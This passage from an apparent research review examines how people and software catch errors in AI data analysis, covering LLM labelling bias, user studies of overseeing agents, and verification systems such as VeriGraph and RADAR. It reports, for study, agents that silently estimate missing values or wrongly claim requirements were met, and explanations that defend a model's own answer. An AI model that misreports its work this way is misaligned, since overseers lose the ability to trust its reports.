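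The errors do more harm when they are concentrated in one group. Suppose the North and the South each send 1,000 emails, including 200 complaints. The model labels every northern email correctly but misses 100 of the southern complaints, perhaps because southern customers complain more politely. Its accuracy is again 95%, but it reports a complaint rate of 20% in the North and 10% in the South, a difference that would be highly significant in a statistical test.

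Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often choices such as the model or the prompt lead to a wrong statistical conclusion. They call this "LLM hacking", whether it happens by accident or on purpose. Eighteen models produced 13 million labels for 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. For each of 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos are more right-wing than Labour ones, the researchers ran the same test with the human labels and with the model's labels, and compared the conclusions.

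The best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases and the smallest in about 50%. The overall rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. For GPT-4o, the errors were:

- It found a difference in 26.3% of cases where the human labels showed none.
- It missed 31.7% of the differences that the human labels showed.
- It reversed the direction of another 4.3%.

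Accurate labels reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but did not remove it. On one task, a model scored 93% on a common measure of labelling accuracy, yet its labels still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Errors were most common when a result was close to the threshold for significance. Some of these errors may be less serious, since a tiny change in the labels can change whether a borderline result is significant. The human labels are also an imperfect reference, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

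A researcher could easily abuse the method deliberately by choosing the model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Using only the seven best models lowered this to 69.7%. A reader who sees one combination in the final report cannot tell how many others the researcher tried.

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 remedies, most of which combine the model's labels with a sample of human ones. Replacing the model's labels with human ones where available left the false positive rate at 30% or more. Statistical corrections, which use the sample to estimate and remove the model's bias, lowered it to about the intended 5% in some cases, but raised the share of real differences missed by as much as 60 percentage points.

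Using only human labels often worked better than using the model's labels. With just 100 human labels, the false positive rate fell to around 10%. With 1,000, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a model. When people can label very few records, adding labels from a strong model can still help. Choosing the model that did best on the human sample lowered the risk of a wrong conclusion by about four percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

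Baumann and colleagues also recommend that researchers choose their models and prompts before seeing any results, and publish the results from every combination they try. This makes it harder to select a convenient answer. But it would not expose an error that all the models share, such as missing the same polite complaints, so they still advise collecting as many expert labels as possible.

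## Studies of people checking AI analyses

Repeated runs and comparison with known results miss some mistakes, so a person has to find them. A trace helps only if someone reads it and notices what is wrong. The earlier model of undetected errors used invented values for d, the chance of catching each error. Experiments with people provide some measured values, which vary a lot depending on what the display shows.

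### Rating true and false claims

Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, describe a chatbot that attaches the steps of an analysis to each figure in its answer. The data are clickstreams, which record the pages that visitors open on a website. In one example, the chatbot reports that 31.3% of users leave between putting an item in the cart and starting to check out. A reader who points at the number sees these steps:

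1. Keep the sessions on mobile devices.
2. Keep the sessions from South Africa.
3. Work out how many reach each stage: 67.3% add an item to the cart and 36% start to check out.
4. Subtract to get 31.3%.

The panel also shows that 31.3% is a share of all South African mobile users. A reader of the sentence alone could have taken it as a share of only those who had put something in the cart.

Law and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 90 people who had jobs related to data analysis and had used chatbots. Each person rated ten statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). One third saw only the statements, another third also saw Python code and its output, and the rest saw the statements with the panels, which the paper calls citations. All ten statements were true in the first experiment, and four were false in the second.

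| Average rating | No explanation | Code | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, all claims true | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Second experiment, true claims | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Second experiment, false claims | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

People who saw no explanation rated the false claims slightly higher than the true ones, so they evidently couldn't tell them apart. Seeing code helped considerably, although 16 of the 30 people who saw it in the second experiment were beginning programmers or had never programmed.

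Two of the false statements misreported a correct result. One put the United States at over 2,000 times as many sessions as Colombia, when the code had computed 1,844. The other two came from a missing filter, the same kind of mistake as leaving in trial account G. One of these gave email's share of traffic among people aged 45 to 70 as about 45%, which was its share among all ages.

### Errors marked in red

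Citations look far better than code for judging false claims, but the comparison has a serious confound. In the citation condition, Law and colleagues coloured each false claim red, along with the number or step in the panel that conflicted with it. The code had no such marks. Participants with citations could therefore have rated every red claim as inaccurate without understanding any of the steps.

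The second experiment therefore tested a system that had already found the errors. It imitated a fact-checking tool in which a second agent recalculates each claim and flags the ones that fail. A real second agent would miss some errors. If it also omitted the age filter, the panel would show the wrong 45% with nothing in red, and the reader would have to notice the missing step. The experiment did not measure how many people would. In the first experiment, which had no red marks, the ratings with citations and with code did not differ significantly. Showing the panels without red marks, or adding the marks to the code too, would separate the effect of the panels from that of the marks.

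Two of the five authors work at a company called Adaptive Machines, and the five were testing their own technique. They make only cautious claims about its practical value because they measured perceived accuracy rather than decisions. Someone who correctly rejects the 45% may still not know the right figure.

### How analysts look for mistakes

In an earlier study, *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) watched 22 employees of a large software company check answers from OpenAI's Code Interpreter, an early data agent. Eight of the ten analyses contained an error, and nobody had marked the errors. The participants could read the written explanation and the code, and could sort and filter the original table, the result and the tables from intermediate steps.

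In 41 of the 52 checks, people began by reading the explanation or the code to see what the AI had done. When they noticed something odd, they often turned to the data. One task was to find the five best-rated Nivea products, and an analyst looking through the tables saw a separate brand called "Nivea Men" that the AI had left out. Another analyst spotted *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films. Some people who didn't know Python followed the code by translating it into SQL, while others lost confidence because they couldn't read it.

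Starting with the AI's explanation can mislead the checker. In one task, the AI had to count how many different products bought in November had been returned, but it counted units instead. An analyst used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the result should look like, found that the actual result matched, and approved it. This took effort, but it only compared the AI's answer with the AI's own method.

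The participants were probably more suspicious than usual, because the practice task had deliberately contained an error.

### Showing one step at a time

Since people tend to start with the procedure, a tool might help by dividing it into smaller pieces. Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, compared three designs:

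- The conversational tool did the whole analysis and then took follow-up requests, much like ChatGPT.
- The stepwise tool stopped after each step to show its assumptions and code, which the user could edit.
- The phasewise tool first listed all its assumptions about the data, then a plan, then the code, and the user could edit each of them.

Eighteen people each did six tasks, two with each tool. Every task had two traps that would cause the AI to make errors without help, such as a genre column with some entries marked "Unknown".

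The participants found checking easier with the two new tools, but in 31 of the 108 tasks they said they had finished while an error remained.

| Tool | Tasks declared finished too early (of 36) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational | 13 | about 9 minutes |
| Phasewise | 10 | about 11 minutes |
| Stepwise | 8 | about 10 minutes |

The stepwise tool did best, but chance could easily explain the differences (p = 0.61), and the study is too small to rule out a useful benefit. The evidence that people feel more in control is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they catch more mistakes. One participant "felt less need for validation" after inspecting each step, which is sensible only if they inspected the steps carefully.

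Participants also wanted to see the data between steps. Some of the AI's code produced only the final result, and several people changed it to produce intermediate tables. For the customer table, a list of the rows that passed both filters would immediately show G among the northern customers.

A later experiment found a clearer benefit, though on school mathematics. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues asked 125 people to find planted errors in worked solutions. People who read ordinary text succeeded 73.5% of the time. The rate was 80.6% for text that appeared step by step with coloured variables, 82.5% for a version resembling program code, and 85.6% for a diagram. The average time per problem fell only slightly, from about 65 seconds with text to 58 with the diagram.

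Of the 500 solutions in the pool, 450 contained an error, so participants had good reason to doubt every one. An analyst whose tool is usually right has less reason to check its work. The mathematics problems were also self-contained, whereas a data analysis can be wrong because a customer is missing from the data, and nobody can discover that by reading the steps more closely.

Some newer tools apply the stepwise idea to charts. In the *DeepVIS* (2025) user study, 32 participants rated a system that shows its reasoning steps above the alternatives. One participant said the steps "sound reasonable and justify the choice made by models", but a wrong analysis can also have steps that sound reasonable.

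### A reasonable process with a wrong answer

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of this problem using Magentic-UI, an agent that looks things up on the web and records each action in text and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used the agent as it was. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 finished attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated one. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. Many participants found the record long and repetitive.

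This supports the objection that showing every step may give readers more than they will check. Summaries are the obvious remedy, so the second study compared three kinds. The figures in the table are for wrong answers only.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's actions | 39% | 427 seconds |
| Short text with links to evidence | 52% | 294 seconds |
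| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 542 seconds |

Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the variation. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little except the process. For the manager's question, "filter, group, average, compare" is a sensible plan whether or not the filter removes trial accounts. A list of requirements would include "excludes trial accounts" as a separate item to check.

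In the third study, the researchers combined the list with the full record and linked each item to the relevant screenshot or text. People who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds, compared with 271 using the ordinary display. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% compared with 73%. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale. The study had only 12 participants, so the size of that rise is very uncertain.

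The ticks next to the requirements may have contributed. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. Law and colleagues, by contrast, marked every error in red. People seem to follow such marks, which helps when the marks are right but may make people overconfident when the marks are wrong.

Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. One participant said they could confirm individual facts but couldn't tell whether the agent had searched everywhere it should have.

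### Explanations that make people accept more

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as relying on LLMs "beyond their warranted capabilities". According to *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), giving people sources reduced their reliance on incorrect answers. An explanation written by a model can increase that reliance.

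In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 members of the public checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals, such as a study's location or main finding. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third saw an explanation from an LLM.

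| Support | Seconds per judgement | Judgements that were right | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% |
| LLM explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% |

The last column can be calculated from the two before it if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. A judgement is right when someone accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one. Subtracting the share of answers accepted from the share of judgements that were right therefore leaves the share of answers that were wrong and rejected minus the share that were wrong and accepted. For the explanation group, this is 80.8 − 86.5 = −5.7 points. These two shares add up to 30 points, so the wrong answers people rejected made up about 12% of all answers, or 40% of the wrong ones.

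The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but they differed greatly in how many errors they caught. Someone who accepted every analysis in this test would be right 70% of the time. A company that measured only overall accuracy would miss the difference in errors caught and might choose the explanations because they were fastest.

The explanations were biased toward the answer the model was given, because the prompt told the model to justify it. Participants, however, read that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. The model did sometimes explain why an answer was wrong, but the test was still close to a worst case. A manager who asks a chatbot to defend its own figure faces a similar problem, since the stated reasoning may support the figure however the model reached it. An explanation that gave the case for and against the answer might do less harm.

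### The time that checking takes

At the speeds Irons and colleagues measured, checking 1,000 extracted facts would take almost 13 hours with the full articles, about nine with three selected paragraphs and about seven with the LLM explanations. The articles were short and written for general readers, so contracts or medical records would probably take longer. The times also cover only correct judgements. For lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of a document, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with an LLM explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than those with the three paragraphs, but that difference was not statistically significant.

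Whether checking saves time depends on how long the work would take without AI. Spending four minutes checking a web agent's answer is worthwhile if the search would have taken an hour, but not if it would have taken three minutes. Many participants in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did the task themselves in a browser, and several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

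Software developers face the same pressure. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), they described shortcuts for doing a "good enough" review of an agent's work after it was finished. Shortcuts are reasonable when mistakes do little harm and tests will catch many of them. For the customer table, checking the control total would be a good shortcut.

### Conclusions that nobody checks

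A verifiable conclusion may still reach a decision maker unchecked. Most of these experiments show what people catch when they check, but give little information about whether people would check on their own, because the researchers asked them to. Law and colleagues showed the panel next to the statement, so nobody had to decide to open it. Irons and colleagues left out articles for which a participant had hardly used the supporting information.

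To catch an error, a reader has to inspect the evidence for the claim and then notice the error, so the two probabilities multiply. A reader who inspects the evidence for 60% of claims and notices 75% of the errors there has a 0.6 × 0.75 = 45% chance of catching an error. A clearer display may help readers notice more of the errors in the evidence they inspect without leading them to inspect more of it.

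In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants chose to verify the AI's work in 230 of 392 trials (58.7%), rejected its help in 114 and delegated fully in 48. Even when they trusted the system, they usually kept some control. But these were choices about what they would do, and people may check less often than they intend.

Requiring people to approve an AI's work does not guarantee that they check it either. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of a tool for reviewing scientific literature, warns that a checkpoint people just click through gives only "the appearance of oversight". *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI for investigations based on public information, calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible use. One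 open question it lists is when reviewers catch errors instead of approving them.

One way to get people to check an answer is to interrupt them before they can accept it. *VArify* (2026), a system for checking answers about food science, combines such interruptions with a display of the evidence. A tool could, for example, have the manager predict the number of qualifying customers in each region before it shows the averages. This would take more of the manager's time, but the manager would then have an expectation that didn't come from the AI.

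### Experts working on their own data

The people in these studies were mostly online participants or technology company employees, and they usually worked with data they had never seen. Experts who know the data might catch far more errors, but they may also accept a wrong answer because it fits what they already believe. *VArify* cites research in which specialists in knowledge graphs, which store facts as networks, trusted wrong LLM answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking visualizations.

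The Bosch study by Guo and colleagues came closest to ordinary expert work, since the participants analysed their own company's data. Some accepted the first plan that the staged tool offered, saying they were short of time. The tool also handled most coding errors without showing them to participants. These observations come from interviews and short sessions, so they can't show how often experts detect errors. Researchers could measure this by planting known errors, with the company's agreement, in the reports that analysts already review each week and counting how many the analysts find.

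## Experiments with systems that keep evidence, reasoning and conclusions separate

People who check an AI's analysis often miss mistakes, so it would help if software kept the evidence, reasoning and conclusion separate and checked some of the links between them. The critics of prompt-to-answer analysis proposed such a design in 2025, and other researchers have since built and tested systems based on similar ideas.

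### DataMosaic's stages

The critics' design, *DataMosaic* by Zhang and colleagues, is meant for facts scattered across documents, images and tables. Suppose the manager's seven customers appear only in emails and contracts. The design would handle the question about average revenue like this:

1. Question decomposition splits the question into sub-questions that each take one step of reasoning, such as which customers are active and paying.
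2. Structure selection picks a table, a graph, a tree or a short description for each sub-question. Customer revenues suit a table, while a question about who has worked with whom suits a graph.
3. The Seek module finds the passages most similar to the sub-question.
4. The Extraction module decides which columns the table needs and fills in the rows from those passages.
5. The Reasoning module answers each sub-question from the extracted table and combines the answers.
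6. The Thinker, a reviewing component, checks the work between stages and can send it back.

The main benefit is that the table exists before any reasoning starts, so a manager could look at it and see that G is a trial account or that D is missing. But an LLM does much of the work at each stage, and the detailed checks described for the Thinker all come before the reasoning, so they could catch a missing column but not an average that wrongly includes G.

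Zhang and colleagues propose the design without experimental results. They give three examples in which a correct table, graph or tree makes a question easy to answer, but they do not measure how often a system would extract the correct structure.

### VeriGraph's three operations

VeriGraph, the system that Jin and colleagues built, is an agent that writes Python and constructs its evidence graph as it works. Three operations add to the graph:

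- Recording a computation happens automatically. After each piece of code runs, the software compares the program's variables before and after, and reads the code to find which variables each new one came from.
- `bind` turns a computed value into a claim. The model writes a sentence with a placeholder, and the software fills in the value.
- `infer` derives a claim from earlier claims. The model has to list those claims and explain the step.

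On the customer table `t`, the agent could write:

```python
kept = t[(t.status == "active") & (t.account == "paying")]
mean = kept.groupby("region").revenue.mean()
c1 = bind("The North averaged {n}.", n=mean["North"])
c2 = bind("The South averaged {s}.", s=mean["South"])
c3 = infer([c1, c2], "South had the highest average.", "120 is more than 100.")
submit_answer(c3)
```

The software inserts 100 and 120, so the model can't miscopy them. It also rejects any `infer` step whose premises are not existing claims. The agent's instructions tell it to confirm that the first two claims exist before using them, so the last two lines would come in a later round. When the agent submits `c3`, the software keeps only the claims that `c3` depends on. A manager who doubts the answer can trace `c3` back to the two averages, and then to the line with the filters.

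The software would still accept a missing account filter or a misleading description of a number, such as "The North's median was {n}" when {n} is a mean. It would apparently also accept a sentence that combines one placeholder with a number the model typed in, although the instructions forbid that.

The paper's own sample report probably contains a mistake of this kind. The agent produced 33 claims from a file of card payments, including one that fee rates range from 10% to 99%, with a mean of 54.3%. Nobody would accept card payments at those rates, so the agent probably misread the column's units. The graph links the claim directly to the column, so a reader who finds the figure odd can easily trace the mistake.

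### VeriGraph's grounding rate

To measure the grounding rate, Jin and colleagues had an LLM split each answer into claims. Software then selected the evidence that best matched each claim, and an LLM judge decided whether that evidence was enough to support the claim. The overall score in the table is the average across the four benchmarks that Jin and colleagues also used to compare direct answers with computed ones.

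| System | Overall score | Grounding rate |
|---|---|---|
| VeriGraph-8B | 73.68 | 87.61% |
| GPT-5.4 with Python | 72.01 | 78.52% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus with Python | 73.22 | 73.57% |
| Qwen3-8B with Python | 62.35 | 59.52% |

The paper claims that VeriGraph-8B's grounding rate is 14.04 points higher than that of the strongest Python agent, Claude 4.5 Opus. Claude 4.5 Opus had the best overall score of the Python agents, but GPT-5.4 had the best grounding rate, and VeriGraph-8B's lead over it is about 9 points. The 28-point gain over Qwen3-8B is more impressive, because VeriGraph-8B is a trained version of that small model.

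The judge's evidence came from the full record of thoughts, code and output for the Python agents, but from the claims in the graph for VeriGraph. VeriGraph's answers consist of claims from that graph, and a sentence is probably easier to match with another sentence than with a printed table, so the format may explain part of VeriGraph's lead. A graph claim that misdescribes a real number could also count as support.

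Jin and colleagues then removed parts of the training to see what each contributed. In the full training, the model first learned to imitate examples of single operations and complete analyses. It then worked on new tasks and received rewards for code that ran, `infer` steps that a judge found valid, and good final answers.

| Training | Overall score | Grounding rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 73.68 | 87.61% |
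| No examples of complete analyses | 37.78 | 95.01% |
| No practice phase | 70.42 | 85.29% |
| Practice with rewards for final answers only | 65.35 | 76.46% |

The model with the highest grounding rate performed worst at analysis. It scored only 6.22 on TableBench, which uses small tables, though it did slightly better than the full version on DSBench, which uses several large tables. A grounding rate counts only the claims an answer makes, so a reply to the manager that stated only the number of customers in the table would have a perfect rate.

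Rewarding only final answers lowered the grounding rate by 11 points compared with the full training, and left the model worse on both measures than one with no practice phase. Jin and colleagues think these rewards favoured long, repetitive analyses, which contain more unsupported claims. Even the full set of rewards would probably not penalise an agent that failed to exclude trial account G but still answered "South", because its code would run, its comparison of 77.5 and 120 would be valid, and its final answer would be right.

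The graph also takes time to build. VeriGraph needed about 25 seconds per question on simple spreadsheet questions and nearly nine minutes on DSBench.

### RADAR's checks

In RADAR, the system that Yan and colleagues compared with DS-STAR in their audit, the model interprets the question, and software checks individual operations against what the agent has seen in the data. RADAR has no graph of claims. (It is separate from the RADAR-T benchmark of flawed tables.)

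RADAR first makes a card for each file, listing its columns and some of its values and noting whether the software read all of the file or only part. The agent then works through eight types of operation, such as loading a table, listing the values in a column or running a database query. The software records the inputs and results of each one, including row counts. It rejects a query before running it in these cases, among others:

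- The query uses a column name that none of the tables contain.
- The query merges two tables without specifying which rows belong together, and the agent has not said that it wants every combination. This rule would have stopped DS-STAR's 25-row table.
- The query filters a text column for a value that the column does not contain.

The rule about filter values applies only after a complete listing of the column. If an agent has seen 20 rows of a country column and none contains "United States", the value may still appear further down. RADAR therefore treats a listing as complete only if

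0 < d ≤ τ and |L| = |set(L)| = d

Here d is the number of different non-blank values in the column, τ is the maximum number of values the software will list, L is the list it returned, and set(L) is L without repeats. If the complete list contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects a filter for "United States" and shows the agent the two real values. If the list is incomplete, RADAR lets the query run.

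The same rule would stop a query for "active" customers in a database that stores them as "A".

Some queries pass the checks but return no rows. An empty result can be correct, so RADAR does not reject it. Instead, RADAR reports the values and matching keys involved, and the agent decides whether to change the query.

### Which errors RADAR prevented

Across the 1,054 tasks, RADAR made 289 silent errors, compared with 405 for DS-STAR, and delivered no result on 24 tasks, compared with 84 for DS-STAR. The improvement varied greatly by type of error.

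| Type of silent error | DS-STAR, share of delivered results | RADAR, share of delivered results |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope or selection | 17.6% | 15.6% |
| Wrong transformation | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| All others | 11.8% | 8.8% |
| Total | 41.8% | 28.1% |

These percentages amount to about 80 fewer transformation errors but only about 10 fewer scope errors. A bad merge often leaves a sign that software can detect, such as a missing pairing condition or an unexpected number of rows. But a query that includes trial account G by mistake looks the same as one written for someone who wanted trial accounts included.

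Showing the agent relevant records before it starts also contributed to the improvement, and seems to have prevented at least as many silent errors as the checks did. Silent errors rose from 289 to 409 when Yan and colleagues removed this step, and to 377 when they instead switched off the checks, along with the feedback and automatic repairs.

RADAR was also cheaper and faster than DS-STAR. On KramaBench, where the agent has to find the right files itself, RADAR cost $1.16 for all 104 tasks and took 89 seconds per task, while DS-STAR cost $3.47 and took 307 seconds per task. On DABStep, the financial benchmark, RADAR did slightly worse on the easy questions, with 80.6% accuracy compared with 86.1% for DS-STAR, a difference of four questions out of 72. On the hard questions, RADAR's accuracy was 47.1% and DS-STAR's was 22.8%.

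### Facts lost in extraction

RADAR works on the original files, whereas a system that first turns documents into a table, as DataMosaic would, can reason only about what the table contains. In *Beyond Isolated Dots*, Zhong, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested this extraction step on 12 tasks with academic, financial, legal and medical documents. The inputs ranged from 64,000 to 1.8 million tokens, and the models received guidance on which columns the table should have.

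The best model scored 42.7% on a measure that combines the share of extracted cells that were correct with the share of required cells that the model found. Retrieving passages first often made the results worse. The models tested were from mid-2025, and current ones may do better. Still, a table with this many wrong or missing cells is a poor basis for an average, even if the later reasoning is careful.

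Training may improve extraction. *Long-Document QA with Chain-of-Structured-Thought and Fine-Tuned SLMs* (2026) includes an example in which a small Llama model fails to organise facts from several documents into a table, while a version trained for the task succeeds. A single chosen example is weak evidence of how often training makes this difference.

*Beyond Top-K* (2026) points out that splitting a financial statement into fixed-size pieces can destroy the layout that gives the figures their meaning, for instance by separating a row from its column headings. It instead leaves the document whole and gives the agent operations for exploring it. The test document would fit into a million-token context window, but the paper considers reading all of it expensive and less reliable for information in some positions.

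Separating the calculation from the answer has a clearer benefit when the data are already in a table. *TableRouter* (2026), which is distinct from *TableRoute*, classifies each question and, depending on the type, either computes statistics from the full table in software or retrieves relevant rows and column summaries. A model then writes the answer in a single call. In a controlled experiment, supplying the computed statistics raised accuracy by up to 40 points even when the model already had every row it needed. The whole system also used an estimated 77% to 95% less computation than putting as much of the table as possible into the prompt.

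### Errors passed between stages

A later stage can correct an earlier one, but it may also accept a wrong result. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) tested pipelines in which one model proposed an answer, a second solved the problem with that answer in view, and a third reviewed the result. The tests used models from 2024 and 2025 and 673 multiple-choice questions covering programming, logic and standardised exams.

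When Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the first of the three stages, it answered the exam questions wrong in 58 of 789 runs. After the other two stages, about 57 final answers were wrong. When the weaker GPT-4o handled the first stage, the later stages reduced the number of wrong answers from 213 to about 84 in 526 runs, but stronger models handled those later stages in half of the runs.

Passing answers along in a fixed, validated format raised accuracy on the programming questions by up to 36 points for some combinations of models. It made little difference for most combinations on the logic questions. The best pipeline never beat Gemini alone by much more than one point. The pipelines with this format cost two to three times as much as a single model, and the slower ones took 20 to 25 seconds per question. Multiple-choice questions give a reviewer little to inspect, so pipelines might do better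 on data analysis that produces intermediate tables.

Kim and colleagues estimated the 17.2-fold amplification of errors in unchecked teams from the extra work visible in the agents' records. By a simpler measure, the share of failed tasks, teams did only about 1.1 to 1.3 times worse than a single agent.

Some of the harm came from dividing work unnecessarily. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A coordinated team assigned separate agents to research the recipe, check the inventory and craft the item, although the recipe was available instantly and every agent could already see the inventory.

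### When hand-offs are worth their cost

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason for keeping the work with one agent. Suppose X is the original data, Y is the correct answer and M is the message that one agent writes for the next. If M depends only on X, a result called the data processing inequality says that

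I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. If the first agent passes on only the average for each region, the next agent can't work out the medians.

The argument assumes that a single agent uses its context perfectly. In experiments with three model families, Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams the same thinking-token budget. The single agents matched or beat the teams on questions that require combining several facts. Tran and Kiela conclude that many reported advantages of teams came from using more computation. They also expect teams to become competitive when a single agent uses its context poorly, as models did in the tests with long inputs.

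*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models both the errors an agent makes as its context grows and the information lost when one agent hands work to another. An agent reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time, adding to its context at each step. In the paper's illustration, the chance of an error rises from about 1% on the first transaction to 5% by the 22nd. A fresh agent starts with a short context, but each hand-off has about a 2% chance of losing something important.

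With these invented values, one agent has a 57% chance of getting all 20 transactions right. Four agents that handle five transactions each have a 71% chance, including the risk from three hand-offs. But if each hand-off failed 18% of the time, their chance would drop to 41%, and the single agent would be the better choice.

Anchan and Sen then measured both drawbacks on a real ledger task. They predicted that dividing the work would start to help at about 10 steps. The divided system outperformed a single agent at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction at each length. They tested one model on one task and did not test the shorter lengths at which a single agent should do better.

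How well the work is divided also matters. Anchan and Sen describe research by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which a division designed by experts raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 on a task with a lot of context. Six frameworks that created teams automatically failed on the same task. On almost all the other tests, asking one model several times and taking the most common answer worked better than those frameworks and often cost less than a tenth as much.

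### Whether stronger models need less structure

If models keep getting better at handling long inputs and using tools, dividing the work among agents may become unnecessary. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the advantage of multi-agent systems over single agents shrank as models improved. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to worsen results on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time.

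In two studies of data analysis, dividing the work among agents helped some models and hurt others. *GISclaw* (2026) tested six models on 50 tasks with geographical data, either as one agent or as a planner and a worker. Five models did moderately better as a single agent, and only the smallest coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, did better with the split. In *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (2026), using a team of agents slightly lowered the scores of models that reason at length and slightly raised those of models that don't. The single agent used about four times as many tokens as the team because its prompt included the instructions for every role each time.

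Other results contradict the prediction. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) set out its hypotheses in advance and tested five models on general assistant tasks with three designs: a simple loop, a design with a separate planner, and a team with a planner, an actor and a rater. The design changed the same model's accuracy by up to 28 points. The paper predicted that stronger models would depend less on the design, but on the harder questions Claude Opus 4.7 gained the most from structure of the three Claude models. The separate planner also did not give the predicted advantage on tasks that involve reading files.

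In *ST-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 working alone scored 11.0 out of 100 on scientific data analysis, while nine of ten team designs scored higher, up to 32.0. The teams did better mainly because they delivered realistic numbers more often. When both delivered such numbers, the best teams met about the same share of the accuracy targets as GPT-5. The teams had also been trained for these tasks, so their structure may not explain the whole difference.

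RADAR's results show no clear trend either. On KramaBench, it beat the best competing system by 0.10 with GPT-4.1-mini, 0.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.13 with GPT-5.6 Luna, on a scale from 0 to 1. The checks and records were useful even with Luna, the strongest of the three models in this test.

Most comparisons that favour a single agent test it against several models that divide the work. Evidence, reasoning and conclusions can be kept separate without dividing the work this way, and VeriGraph and RADAR each rely on one main agent. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), a single model that played all the roles of a team in turn matched or slightly beat the team at a much lower cost, partly because it could reuse computation from earlier turns. An agent working this way could save the filtered customer table and the two averages for the manager to inspect, and still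 have the original seven rows in its context when it writes the answer.
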